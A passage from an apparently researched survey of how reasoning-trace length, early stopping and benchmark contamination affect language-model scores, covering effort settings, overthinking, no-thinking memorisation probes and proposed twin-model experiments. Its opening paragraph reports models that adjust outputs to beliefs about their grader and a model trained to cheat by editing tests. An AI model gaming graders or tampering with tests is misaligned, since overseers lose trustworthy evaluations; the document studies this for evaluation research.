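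The experiments tested an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, but not K3. On short Python tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted K2.5's use of comprehensions by an average of 2 percentage points. The shift was 15 points in a version that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained on coding tasks where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. The same kind of training raised the shift in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 33 points to 86. K2.5's low starting figure isn't good evidence that Moonshot's models lacked the tendency before K3, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a Kimi model.

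## What happens when thinking time is changed deliberately

Fireworks AI found that lowering Kimi K3's effort setting hurt its answers more than retraining it to write less did. Experiments that change how much a model thinks, like this one, can show what the extra tokens do. Comparing the long and short traces that a model happens to produce is less informative, because models write more on harder problems.

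### Reaching an answer sooner or only stopping sooner

A model told to be brief may find its answer faster, or it may reason as usual and stop earlier. Final accuracy and trace length are not enough to tell which happened. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers*, therefore compared pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. If a run was still going at that point, they closed its trace and recorded which option the model favoured, similar to how other researchers locate a commitment point. If brevity speeds up the search, the brief run should be ahead even before either run finishes.

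The main tests used GPQA-Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro. One prompt gave Qwen3-14B its token limit and an instruction to reason concisely. It shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%, but raising the stated limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median GPQA-Diamond trace only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. The prompt mostly made the model stop sooner. When traces were cut off at the same length, runs with and without the prompt were about equally accurate, with differences between −0.9 and +2.0 points across the two benchmarks.

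Another instruction asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer, and it worked better. After 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. Some of that gain came from finishing early, since 31.9% of the instructed runs had already ended with the right answer, compared with 18.2% of the others. But the instructed runs were also 2.7 points more accurate in pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction seems to have improved the reasoning a little. By 2,048 tokens, the overall lead had shrunk to 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

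OpenAI trained the effort settings into its gpt-oss models. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort run of these models finish, then cut off the high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The lower-effort runs were more accurate by 14.5 to 26.3 points. The comparison favours the lower setting because it is always made just when the lower-effort run has reached its answer, so the gap alone doesn't show that the lower setting searches much more efficiently.

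Cutting every trace at 512 tokens gives a fairer comparison. The lower settings still led by 2.8 to 19.0 points, but most of that lead came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't. When neither had finished, the differences were small and went in both directions. High effort could also be more accurate once allowed to finish. A short trace from gpt-oss at low effort therefore mainly reflects early stopping, and we shouldn't count it as evidence of efficient skill or recall.

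Early stopping also made the models overconfident. The model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the finished lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the high-effort runs at the same length.

### Losing a correct answer

More thinking can correct a wrong answer, but it can also lead a model to abandon a right one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens. They split each trace at its line breaks and, after every piece, added a sentence saying that the answer had suddenly become clear, which forced the model to give one. When the model had a correct answer at some point, they called the extra text verbose overthinking if the final answer was also correct, and harmful overthinking if it was wrong.

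| Model and benchmark | Accuracy with no thinking | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct answer | Correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Full traces did far better than no thinking in all four rows, so thinking helped overall despite the losses. The last column shows the traces that contained a correct answer but ended with a wrong one. It equals the gap between the two columns before it, because stopping at the right moment would have kept those answers correct.

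Stopping a model at its first correct answer requires already knowing the answer. The method also gives credit for lucky guesses. If a model picked one of GPQA's four options at random at ten points in its trace, it would pick the correct one at least once 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10). Real answers don't change that randomly, but some of the "lost" answers on GPQA were probably just passing guesses. Luck is a poor explanation for the losses on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also found more losses on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, the opposite of what guessing would produce.

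These rates seem to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that models rarely change a right answer once they have written it. The results probably differ because Kang and colleagues counted answers that appeared in the text, whereas forcing an answer after every line also picks up answers the model might never have given on its own.

Some losses are reasoning errors. When asked what would decrease if gulls disappeared, one model correctly answered krill, then switched to herring, even though its own explanation implied that herring would increase.

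Caldarella and colleagues also tried ending the trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row, a rule that doesn't need the answer key. On average across models that answer questions about images, waiting for five unchanged steps cut the trace from 17.2 steps to 8.9 and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for two cut it to 5.1 steps and lowered accuracy to 63.2%. The text removed was therefore slightly useful on balance, though it sometimes did harm.

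The paper also reports that this rule raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4% with five steps, but that figure is doubtful. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of traces that ever reached a correct answer. Cutting the same traces short can't increase that share, yet the sum rises from 76.6% to 82.7%.

### A counting question with irrelevant numbers

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy. In one of them, Misleading Math, each question starts with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds one to five irrelevant statements with numbers in them, for instance about probabilities, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. With little or no thinking, the models got nearly all of the 2,500 generated questions right.

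They then varied the amount of thinking in two ways. In one, they asked for more thinking, either with phrases such as "think harder" and a token allowance or, for OpenAI's models, with the built-in effort levels. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its traces got longer, while accuracy stayed roughly flat for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3.

In the other, they didn't mention length. They sampled five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five irrelevant statements, R1's accuracy was about 70% among its shortest responses and 30% among its longest.

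R1's accuracy dropped more than Opus 4's, but its drop is weaker evidence that longer thinking does harm, because the researchers didn't control how long R1 thought in that test. R1 may have written its longest responses when the irrelevant numbers had already confused it. When the researchers did ask R1 to think longer, its accuracy didn't fall. Opus 4's result is better evidence of harm, although a phrase like "think harder" could also lead a model to treat an easy question as a hard one.

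The same split appeared on logic-grid puzzles. As the researchers requested more thinking, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered. When they did not specify an amount of thinking, longer responses were consistently less accurate.

A variant of the counting task bears more directly on overfitting. It imitates famous puzzles such as the birthday paradox, which concerns how many people a room needs before two of them probably share a birthday. In the imitation, a room holds n people, there is a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often named the paradox and then applied its complicated solution.

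When the researchers requested thinking, o3 did better on these questions if they contained more irrelevant statements, which made the paradox harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues conclude that models apply memorised solutions to familiar-looking problems. They couldn't read o3's traces, so for that model they infer this from accuracy alone. Still, the results suggest that recall could also lengthen a trace by supplying an unnecessarily complicated method.

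All three models date from the first half of 2025, and the researchers designed the tasks to expose failures. Longer thinking did not cause this damage on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The results show that extra thinking can hurt, but not how often it hurts current models in normal use.

### Continuing a trace or starting again

DeepSeek's "aha moment" suggests that a trace can contain a point where the model suddenly becomes able to solve the problem. Researchers look for such points by cutting a trace at successive places, sampling several continuations from each, and finding where the continuations begin to succeed. Bulut (2026) points out in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* that this can happen either because the text so far contains a valuable insight or because the remaining work has become short enough to fit the continuation's token limit.

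Bulut separated these with a control that starts the problem again from nothing:

1. The model works on a problem with a limit of 16,384 tokens.
2. Bulut cuts the trace at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and samples four continuations from each, with 1,024 more tokens for reasoning. The share that succeed after a cut at token t is p(t).
3. The model also makes four fresh attempts at each of four limits, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The share that succeed with C tokens is R(C), and Bulut estimates the values between the tested limits.
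4. The advantage of the partial trace is p(t) − R(t + 1,024), which compares continuing with restarting at the same total number of tokens.

Suppose three of four continuations succeed after a cut at token 3,072. Each has used 4,096 tokens in total, so the fair comparison is with fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens. If one in four of those succeeds, the advantage is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Bulut classed a problem as dependent on its particular partial trace if the continuations' success rate was at least 75%, the advantage was at least 0.5, and the success rate of fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens was below 75%.

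The experiment tested two small open models, Ministral-3 3B and Gemma-4 E4B, on 89 competition problems, giving 178 problem-model pairs. Only one pair met all the conditions, which is very few even out of the 51 pairs where a breakthrough partway through could have appeared. In 84 of the other pairs, the model never solved the problem reliably, and in the remaining 43 it could do so from the first 16 tokens.

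Partial traces were still useful. Bulut examined 13 Ministral problems where reliable success appeared only at the last cut. Continuing from the partial trace beat restarting on all nine problems whose matching restart limit was within the tested range, with a median advantage of 0.31. But at the largest restart limit, fresh attempts reached 75% success on 11 of the 13. In most cases, the partial trace saved tokens on a solution the model could also have reached from scratch.

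This is good evidence against the idea that the long traces were padding. If the first several thousand tokens had contributed nothing, continuing for 1,024 more would have worked no better than starting over with 1,024, and so probably worse than starting over with the full total. The nine wins may overstate the benefit, though, because Bulut chose these problems partly for their successful continuations and didn't select the restarts that way.

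The restart results also show that a larger thinking budget helps some models much more than others. On a set of 49 newer problems, leaving out those solved almost at once, Ministral solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens, 19% with 2,048, 45% with 4,096 and 79% with 8,192. Gemma solved between 10% and 12% at every budget, so something other than the number of tokens seems to have limited it, at least up to 8,192. Both models are small, and Bulut ran them in a compressed form, so large models trained with much more RLVR could behave differently.

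### Predicting success without reading the trace

Several research groups have reported that a model's activations near the start of a trace predict whether its answer will be right. If so, a developer could abandon bad attempts early. Bulut argues that such predictors may measure only the difficulty of the problem, not anything about the particular attempt.

The usual measure of such a predictor is AUROC, the same ranking measure as for the contamination detectors. Here it compares correct attempts with wrong ones, ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. When the data include several attempts at each problem, AUROC splits into two parts:

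AUROC = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems)

λ is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A predictor that knows only the problem gives every attempt at it the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. It can still look impressive overall. Take the earlier example of two problems with ten attempts each, nine of them correct on the easy problem and one on the hard problem. There are 10 × 10 = 100 correct-wrong pairs.

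| Pair | Number of pairs | Credit for a predictor that knows only difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on easy, wrong on hard | 81 | 81 |
| Both on the same problem | 18 | 9 |
| Correct on hard, wrong on easy | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90, although the predictor knows nothing about any individual attempt.

Bulut found nearly the same number in real data. For 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses to 91,573 problems, Bulut scored each response by how often the other responses to the same problem were correct. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other response. This score, which uses neither the trace nor the wording of the problem, had an AUROC of 0.873. Published results for predictors that use activations range from 0.79 to 0.95.

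Bulut then rebuilt one of those predictors, which reads activations after four tokens, and applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers to compare. The within-problem AUROC remained at chance at all ten points tested, up to 512 tokens.

Early activations carried a little information. A predictor that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Much of the signal came from three problems that the model rarely failed. On two of them, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning.

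This result seems to conflict with the report by Chen and colleagues that the first 50 tokens were enough to choose the better half of a set of responses to the same problem. The two studies used different models and different signals, so both findings could hold. But any claim that an early feature of a trace reveals good reasoning needs to be tested by comparing responses to the same problem.

### Gains beyond the training range

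If training has only taught a model to write at a certain length, we wouldn't expect much benefit from going far beyond that length. Tillman calls it compute extrapolation when performance keeps improving past the amount of computation per task used in training.

A few unusually long training tasks shouldn't decide where that limit lies, so Tillman sets it at the 99th percentile. The limit N is the amount per task such that 99% of all training computation went to tasks using N or less. Two numbers then describe the extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope p compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend would predict:

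performance at x = f(N) + p · [f(x) − f(N)]

Here f is the curve fitted to performance below N. Suppose a model's N corresponds to 100,000 tokens, its accuracy there is 60%, and f predicts 70% at a million tokens. If the model scores 65%, the slope is 0.5. If its accuracy stops improving at two million tokens, the ceiling is 20 times N.

Tillman says that o1 and R1 lacked this ability and that AI companies began to master it only within the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Tests of small open models fit the first half of that claim. *e3* (2025) found that most of them improved on AIME as the token limit rose to about 16,000, but gained little when it rose to 32,000. The test is imperfect because a model that usually finishes within 16,000 tokens won't use a higher limit.

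*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested this more directly by adding phrases such as "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. One 7-billion-parameter model maintained its accuracy better than the alternatives through six additions, but dipped at eight. A version trained by a simpler method got worse with every increase. Making these models express more doubt did not reliably improve their search for a solution.

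The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that many models used to plateau quickly on hacking tasks, but that frontier models since November 2025 have made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Another AISI study tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated network attacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. That study includes models from before and after November 2025, so its overall trend doesn't show when the change happened.

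The gains extend beyond hacking. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, success on software tasks rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost.

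None of this measures compute extrapolation exactly. Outsiders don't know how much computation the companies used per task in training, so apparent extrapolation could result from training on longer tasks. These budgets also cover agents, which take many actions and read the results, so they don't measure the length of a single thinking trace. Some tasks need a minimum amount of work, and AISI suggests that benchmark scores keep rising partly because each larger budget is enough for another group of longer tasks. On those tasks, the smaller budget may simply have ended the run before the model could finish.

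Even so, memorised habits are a poor explanation for continued gains on this scale. A model that has memorised an answer can give it early and doesn't need another ten million tokens. A habit of rechecking would use the tokens without solving more tasks. To keep solving new tasks, a model has to make progress it can build on, or at least distinguish failed attempts from successful ones.

The second possibility requires less ability than it may seem to. If each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of success, an agent that makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10). The agent also needs a signal that it has succeeded, which hacking and programming tasks often provide, since a break-in either works or doesn't and the agent can run a program's tests. Part of the gain from very large budgets could therefore come from persistence rather than deeper reasoning.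 Persistence would still be a real ability on new tasks, but it might help much less when the model can't check its answer.

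## Tests that would separate ability from overfitting

Giving a model more time to think shows whether it can use the time, but not whether it had already seen the questions. To test for that, testers must also change the questions. The table lists the results that each explanation of a score predicts when the questions change. It adds narrow drilling, a form of benchmark-targeted training, to the four explanations of trace length.

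| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real search | Stopping the trace early costs many correct answers, on fresh variants as well as on the originals | Forced answers are as accurate early in the trace as at the end |
| Trained habit | Much of the trace comes after the commitment point, and removing that part costs little | Removing that part costs many correct answers |
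| Efficient skill | Scores and commitment points are about the same on originals and fresh variants | The score falls, or the model commits much later, on the variants |
| Recall | Without thinking, the model does better on the originals than on the variants | The model does equally well on both without thinking |
| Narrow drilling | The score holds on fresh variants but falls on other problems in the same subject | The gains carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problem |

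Trace length alone doesn't count against any of the five.

### Answering with no trace

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for memorised answers by making models respond without a thinking trace. With open models, they start the response with words that lead into the final answer, so the model can only fill it in. With closed models, they ask for only the answer.

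A capable model can solve some problems without writing anything down, so the researchers compare its answers on each original question and a fresh variant. In one original, Jack's stack of 6 books is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the model must give the average number of pages per book. The answer is 12 × 80 / 6 = 160. In the variant, Emily's stack of 5 notebooks is 15 inches thick, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer is 270. A model that does the arithmetic internally should solve both about equally often, while a model that has learned to associate the story with 160 has an advantage only on the original.

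One language model writes the variants, changing the story and replacing the numbers with others of about the same size. Two others check the solution, and both must accept it. The researchers also made reworded versions with the original numbers, to test whether a model still gives a memorised answer when the wording changes.

The first test of the probe used two mathematics models whose developers had confirmed training them on the official training questions of GSM8K and MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes. Those questions stood in for leaked test questions. GSM1K, a set of primary-school problems published after both models' training data ended, served as the clean comparison. The table gives accuracy when the models answer without a thinking trace.

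| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Fresh variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (seen in training) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (seen in training) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (not seen) | 16.0% | | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (not seen) | 23.3% | | 22.2% |

Both models scored 17 to 18 points higher on MATH questions they had seen than on the variants, and neither had a clear advantage on GSM1K. More than half of the MATH advantage remained when the questions were reworded, so the models had learned more than the exact text. Methods that ask a model to complete a question word for word would miss much of this.

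### The score for contamination

Lan and colleagues convert the gap between originals and variants into a score they call Contamination Confidence. They start from the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had no advantage on the originals. Then they calculate

B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p) if p is below 1/e (about 0.37), and B = 1 otherwise

C = B / (B + 1)

B is an upper limit on how strongly the data favour contamination over no contamination. C converts B into a probability, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand. A p-value of 0.05 gives B ≈ 2.5 and C ≈ 0.71, and a p-value of 0.001 gives B ≈ 53 and C ≈ 0.98. Because B is an upper limit, a C of 0.71 means that the probability of contamination is at most 71% under that assumption. B can't fall below 1, so C can't fall below 0.5, and a low score is therefore a lack of evidence for contamination rather than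 evidence that a model is clean.

Lan and colleagues tested the probe on controlled leaks by contaminating two models. They split each benchmark in half, reworded one half in six ways, and trained the models on those versions with worked solutions, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The models' ordinary scores rose on the leaked half and stayed about the same on the other. The probe's scores were close to 1 for the leaked halves and, judged by accuracy, about 0.55 to 0.57 for the held-out halves.

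The researchers present C as a measure of both how likely and how severe the contamination is. It measures severity poorly because it depends heavily on the number of questions. When they tested one of their contaminated models on 50 questions without thinking, it correctly answered 28% of the originals and 18% of the variants, and C was 0.58. With 100 questions, the percentages were the same, but C was 0.79. With 1,000 questions, the gap was again 10 points, but C was 1.00. The gap between the two percentages is a better measure of how much the model remembers.

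### Results on public models

Lan and colleagues then applied the probe to the GSM8K test questions and MATH-500. Each cell lists three values: accuracy without thinking on the original questions, accuracy without thinking on the variants, and C.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7% and 28.1%, C = 0.62 | 34.0% and 32.4%, C = 0.52 |
| Qwen3 | 27.8% and 27.1%, C = 0.50 | 29.4% and 26.0%, C = 0.72 |
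| GPT-4o | 55.7% and 53.0%, C = 0.86 | 38.0% and 32.9%, C = 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% and 53.7%, C = 0.55 | 39.6% and 37.6%, C = 0.55 |

Qwen2.5-Math belongs to a model family that could complete more than half of MATH-500's questions word for word, but its accuracy on the benchmark shows almost no sign of contamination. The researchers found the leak by recording the probability that the model gave to the tokens of the correct answer, which averaged 0.330 on the original questions and 0.256 on the variants. This difference put C above 0.998.

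OpenAI doesn't give outsiders those probabilities for its models, so the evidence on GPT-5.1 comes only from its answers. GPT-5.1's 2.0-point gap on MATH-500 is slightly larger than Qwen2.5-Math's 1.6-point gap. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out overfitting in GPT-5.1, and Lan and colleagues say they make no claim about its training data.

### Why a full trace hides memorisation

Without writing out its working, Qwen2.5-Math scored 42.3% on reworded GSM8K training questions and 33.2% on the variants. When it could write out its working, it scored 95.8% on the training questions and 96.2% on the variants. The gap disappears because writing out the steps lets the model solve the problems whose answers it doesn't remember.

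Writing a trace can also make a model less likely to repeat a remembered answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took primary-school problems that models trained on R1's traces could solve without a trace, and changed one number in each. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts on 32% of the edited English problems without a trace, compared with 20% when it could write a new trace. About 10% of the edited problems had the same answer as before, so some of these matches were correct. The drop is still some evidence that the trace helped the model recompute the answer.

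Checking for the old answer is more direct than comparing accuracy, and testers could easily add it to the no-thinking probe. If a model outputs 160 pages as the average for Emily's notebooks, recall explains the answer much better than an arithmetic error does.

With full working, Qwen2.5-Math scored no higher on the GSM8K training questions, which it had certainly seen, than on new problems of the same kind. By the strict definition, that isn't benchmark overfitting. The no-thinking probe detects that a model has learned particular answers, but a separate comparison with full traces is needed to show whether this raised the score. GSM8K is too easy for that comparison, because a model that solves 96% of the variants has almost nothing to gain from memory.

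The probe also needs more testing on reasoning models. The two mathematics models normally write fairly short solutions, and the researchers ran the contaminated Qwen3-8B with its thinking turned off. These tests don't measure how much a model that normally writes 10,000-token traces can do without one, and forcing it to skip the trace might disrupt it in other ways.

### Where the probe could fail

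The comparison depends on variants that are as hard as the originals. Human raters judged 93 of 100 GSM8K variants and 94 of 100 MATH variants equal in difficulty to their originals. But problems that are equally hard when the steps are written out may not be equally hard when they aren't. The problem about Jack's books needs only 12 / 6 = 2 and 2 × 80, and the one about Emily's notebooks needs 15 / 5 = 3 and 3 × 90. A 14-inch stack of 5 notebooks with 85 pages to the inch takes the same steps, but 2.8 × 85 is harder to do in one step. People who write benchmark questions tend to choose convenient numbers, and a careless change could make the arithmetic harder.

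The GSM1K results largely remove this worry for primary-school mathematics, because the same procedure produced variants that were no harder overall. The held-out halves do the same for the contaminated models. Anyone who applies the probe to another subject would need a similar set of questions that the model can't have seen.

Changing numbers also doesn't work for tasks that have none. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) offers one alternative, with 149 versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles that keep the structure of the reasoning but change the details and the solution. Eleven leading models of the time solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating a solution that no longer fitted. They also over-elaborated, much as o3 and others did when a question resembled the birthday paradox.

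Such variants can be too close to the original to measure ability fairly. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered famous puzzles to make them easy for people, but even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the setting was also changed, so the familiar wording had been prompting the wrong answer and the first results understated the models' ability. A variant with a new story and new numbers, like Emily's notebooks, is less likely to mislead a model.

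A new story may itself lower a model's score if the model is less used to its names and objects. *MemoReason* (2026) separates the effect of unfamiliar names from the effect of changed answers by replacing the people and things in a document with fictitious ones. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answers, but only three did when the answers stayed the same. Unfamiliar names alone therefore had little effect on most of these models. Testers can measure that effect by including some variants with unchanged answers, and then subtract it.

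Testing a model on close variants of benchmark questions will not reveal overfitting if the model has learned the style of question rather than memorised answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen 3 questions in the style of GSM8K with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason about the next question, while the second may complete a familiar pattern. A thoroughly drilled model would do equally well on the originals and the variants, with or without a thinking trace.

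Lan and colleagues consider this the right result, because a model that solves variants it has never seen has learned to solve that kind of problem. Testing for broader mathematical skill requires other kinds of problems.

Comparing scores on old and new editions of the same exam is a weaker but more convenient test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) re-evaluated models trained with reinforcement learning, using AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. LIMR, which is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points higher than its base model on AIME 2024 (30.7% against 20.7%) but 0.9 points lower on AIME 2025 (7.8% against 8.7%). The researchers call this overfitting. Training on AIME-style problems should have helped with both exams, so the cause was probably narrower. A plausible one is that AIME 2024 questions leaked into Qwen2.5's training data.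 However, the 2025 exam was also harder, and each exam has only 30 questions, so one correct answer is worth 3.3 points.

### Longer responses to altered questions

If recall can make a trace shorter, disrupting recall should make it longer. *MSCR* (2025) reports a possible example of this effect. The MSCR program replaces a single word of a mathematics question with one that should keep the meaning and the answer the same. It tries replacements one at a time until the model gives a wrong answer, and a second language model confirms the error.

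All 12 open models gave longer responses on average to the altered questions. On GSM8K, the average length rose from 412 to 882 tokens for Google's small gemma-3-4b, and from 727 to 1,294 for the 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. Some individual responses grew more than tenfold. On MATH-500, the average increases ranged from 4% to 54%.

Lost recall probably doesn't explain most of this. The replacements are meant to leave the answer unchanged, so a remembered answer would still be correct. Lan and colleagues also found that more than half of the advantage from memory remained when they rewrote the whole question, and changing one word should reduce it less.

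Two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B allow a further check, because they share any questions that leaked into the base model's training data. On GSM8K, responses from the version trained on R1's long traces grew by 82%, while those from the ordinary version grew by 8%. Training on long traces could explain that difference, but a shared leak can't. On MATH-500, responses from the two models grew by similar amounts (40% and 44%), so the pattern doesn't hold across both benchmarks.

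Confusion fits better, but the figures probably exaggerate it, because the program keeps searching until the model fails. Suppose a model solves a question 99% of the time, and the program tries 50 replacements that have no effect on it. The chance of at least one wrong answer is about 40% (1 − 0.99^50). Wrong responses also tend to be long, as Hochlehnert and colleagues confirmed across six mathematics benchmarks, so the average length would rise even if none of the replacements confused the model. Some of the printed examples look like such cases, including one where the only change is from "What is" to "What Is".

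Other replacements do change the question. In one problem, repairs increased the value of an $80,000 house by 150%, and the program changed "by" to "to". The owner had spent $130,000 in total, so he makes $70,000 in the original. If the value rose only to 150% of the purchase price, the house is worth $120,000 and he loses $10,000. A longer trace is a sensible response to such a change.

In a better test, OpenAI's o3 answered questions that the program had altered to defeat a different model, gemma-3-27b, so the search hadn't selected o3's own chance failures. Even so, o3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 97.4% on the original questions to 81.5% on the altered ones. Some of the replacements must therefore have misled o3 or changed the correct answer. *MSCR* doesn't report how long o3's responses were.

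Researchers could separate lost recall from confusion by choosing the replacements in advance, applying them to leaked and unleaked questions, and including both correct and incorrect responses in the analysis. The traces should lengthen more on the leaked questions if the cause is lost recall, and about equally on both sets if it is confusion.

### A combined design

All numbers in this proposed design are invented. Three models each score 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The testers write a fresh variant of every question and run each model on both sets, with a full trace and without thinking. They also interrupt the full traces at regular intervals to find the commitment point.

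| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on originals | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Score on variants | 78% | 55% | 78% |
| Originals answered without thinking | 12% | 45% | 12% |
| Variants answered without thinking | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Commitment point, originals (tokens) | 3,000 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Commitment point, variants (tokens) | 3,000 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| Trace length, originals (tokens) | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
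| Share of trace after first candidate answer, originals | 20% | 25% | 68% |

Model A's score reflects ability on this kind of problem. Its 2-point drop is within the margin of error of nearly 4 points for two sets of 1,000 questions. It also commits to an answer at the same point in its thinking trace on both sets.

Model B is overfitted. It scores 25 points higher on the original benchmark problems than on new variants of the same kind. The variants' difficulty doesn't explain this gap, because Models A and C lose only 2 points on them. Without thinking, Model B answers many more originals than variants, and it commits to an answer almost six times later on the variants. Both results suggest that it recalls the originals. Its traces on the originals are still as long as Model A's, so trace length would not have revealed the overfitting.

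The figures for B also allow a rough estimate of how much of the excess comes from remembered answers. If B could answer 10% of the questions without thinking even if it remembered none of the answers, it must remember about 39% of them to reach 45% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.10 ≈ 0.45). If it then solves 55% of the remaining questions by reasoning, its total is about 72% (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.55). The other 7 or 8 points could come from memorised solutions that B can reproduce only by writing them out, which a no-thinking probe would not detect. The estimate assumes that the remembered questions are no easier than the others.

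Model C has the same ability as A but is inefficient. It has usually settled on its answer by token 3,000, and more than two thirds of its trace comes after the first candidate answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found similar behavior in a real model, Nemotron-32B, which often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of its trace and then went on reflecting. To confirm that C's checking is mostly unnecessary, the testers could cut off its traces at the first candidate answer and measure how much accuracy drops.

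The design can't distinguish a broadly skilled Model A from one trained heavily on this type of problem, so it needs a further test on other types. Neither this design nor success on private tasks, such as Kimi K3's, rules out reasoning aimed at the grader. The design also needs a large benchmark. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that small models' scores on exams of 30 or 40 questions had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, enough to hide many real differences.

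### Twin models

Even a clear result for Model B would leave its training history to be inferred. The decisive experiment controls that history. Researchers would train two copies of one model in the same way, except that one copy's data includes a randomly chosen half of the test questions. The other copy would get the same number of similar questions from elsewhere, so that both have equal practice. Then the researchers would measure the commitment point of both twins on both halves of the test. The results might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

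| Average commitment point (tokens) | Leaked half | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Contaminated twin | 1,200 | 2,700 |

The contaminated twin commits to an answer 1,800 tokens earlier than the clean one on the leaked half and 300 tokens earlier on the held-out half. The 300 tokens are a general benefit that extends to questions it wasn't trained on, and the other 1,500 are the effect of training on the leaked questions. If both twins' traces averaged 4,000 tokens on both halves, the experiment would show that recall can move the commitment point without shortening the trace. If the contaminated twin's traces were also shorter, but only on the leaked half, that would be the first direct support for the popular link between recall and short traces.

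The researchers should repeat this with leaks of bare answers, of worked traces and of reinforcement learning problems. A third copy, trained on many close imitations of the test questions but none of the questions themselves, would show the effect of drilling. They would also need to train each copy several times, since two runs on identical data can differ.

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment. Two groups, Kocyigit and Yildirim, and Wang, Li and colleagues, already have suitable clean and contaminated models. Lan and colleagues have models contaminated with half of the questions, with the other half held out. None of the three groups reports when the models committed to an answer. This isn't especially difficult to measure in open models by forcing an answer after every sentence of a trace, as Scalena and colleagues have already done. Small models would be enough for a first attempt,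 though larger ones may memorise more and recall it differently.

Closed models are much harder to test. Outsiders can't train a twin of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. If the company hides the trace, they also can't cut it at a chosen point and make the model continue, so they can't locate the commitment point. A token count shows only whether the whole trace got longer on the variants. The no-thinking probe also needs more questions without access to probabilities. In tests by Lan and colleagues, about 50 to 100 questions were enough with probabilities, and 200 to 500 when the researchers could see only whether the answers were right.

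Lan and colleagues warn that instructing a model to give only an answer may no longer switch off its thinking as companies train their models more heavily to reason step by step. GPT-5.1 followed this instruction in about 99% of cases or more, with no reasoning tokens reported. Some variants would also lose their value after one use if the company kept the questions and trained on them.

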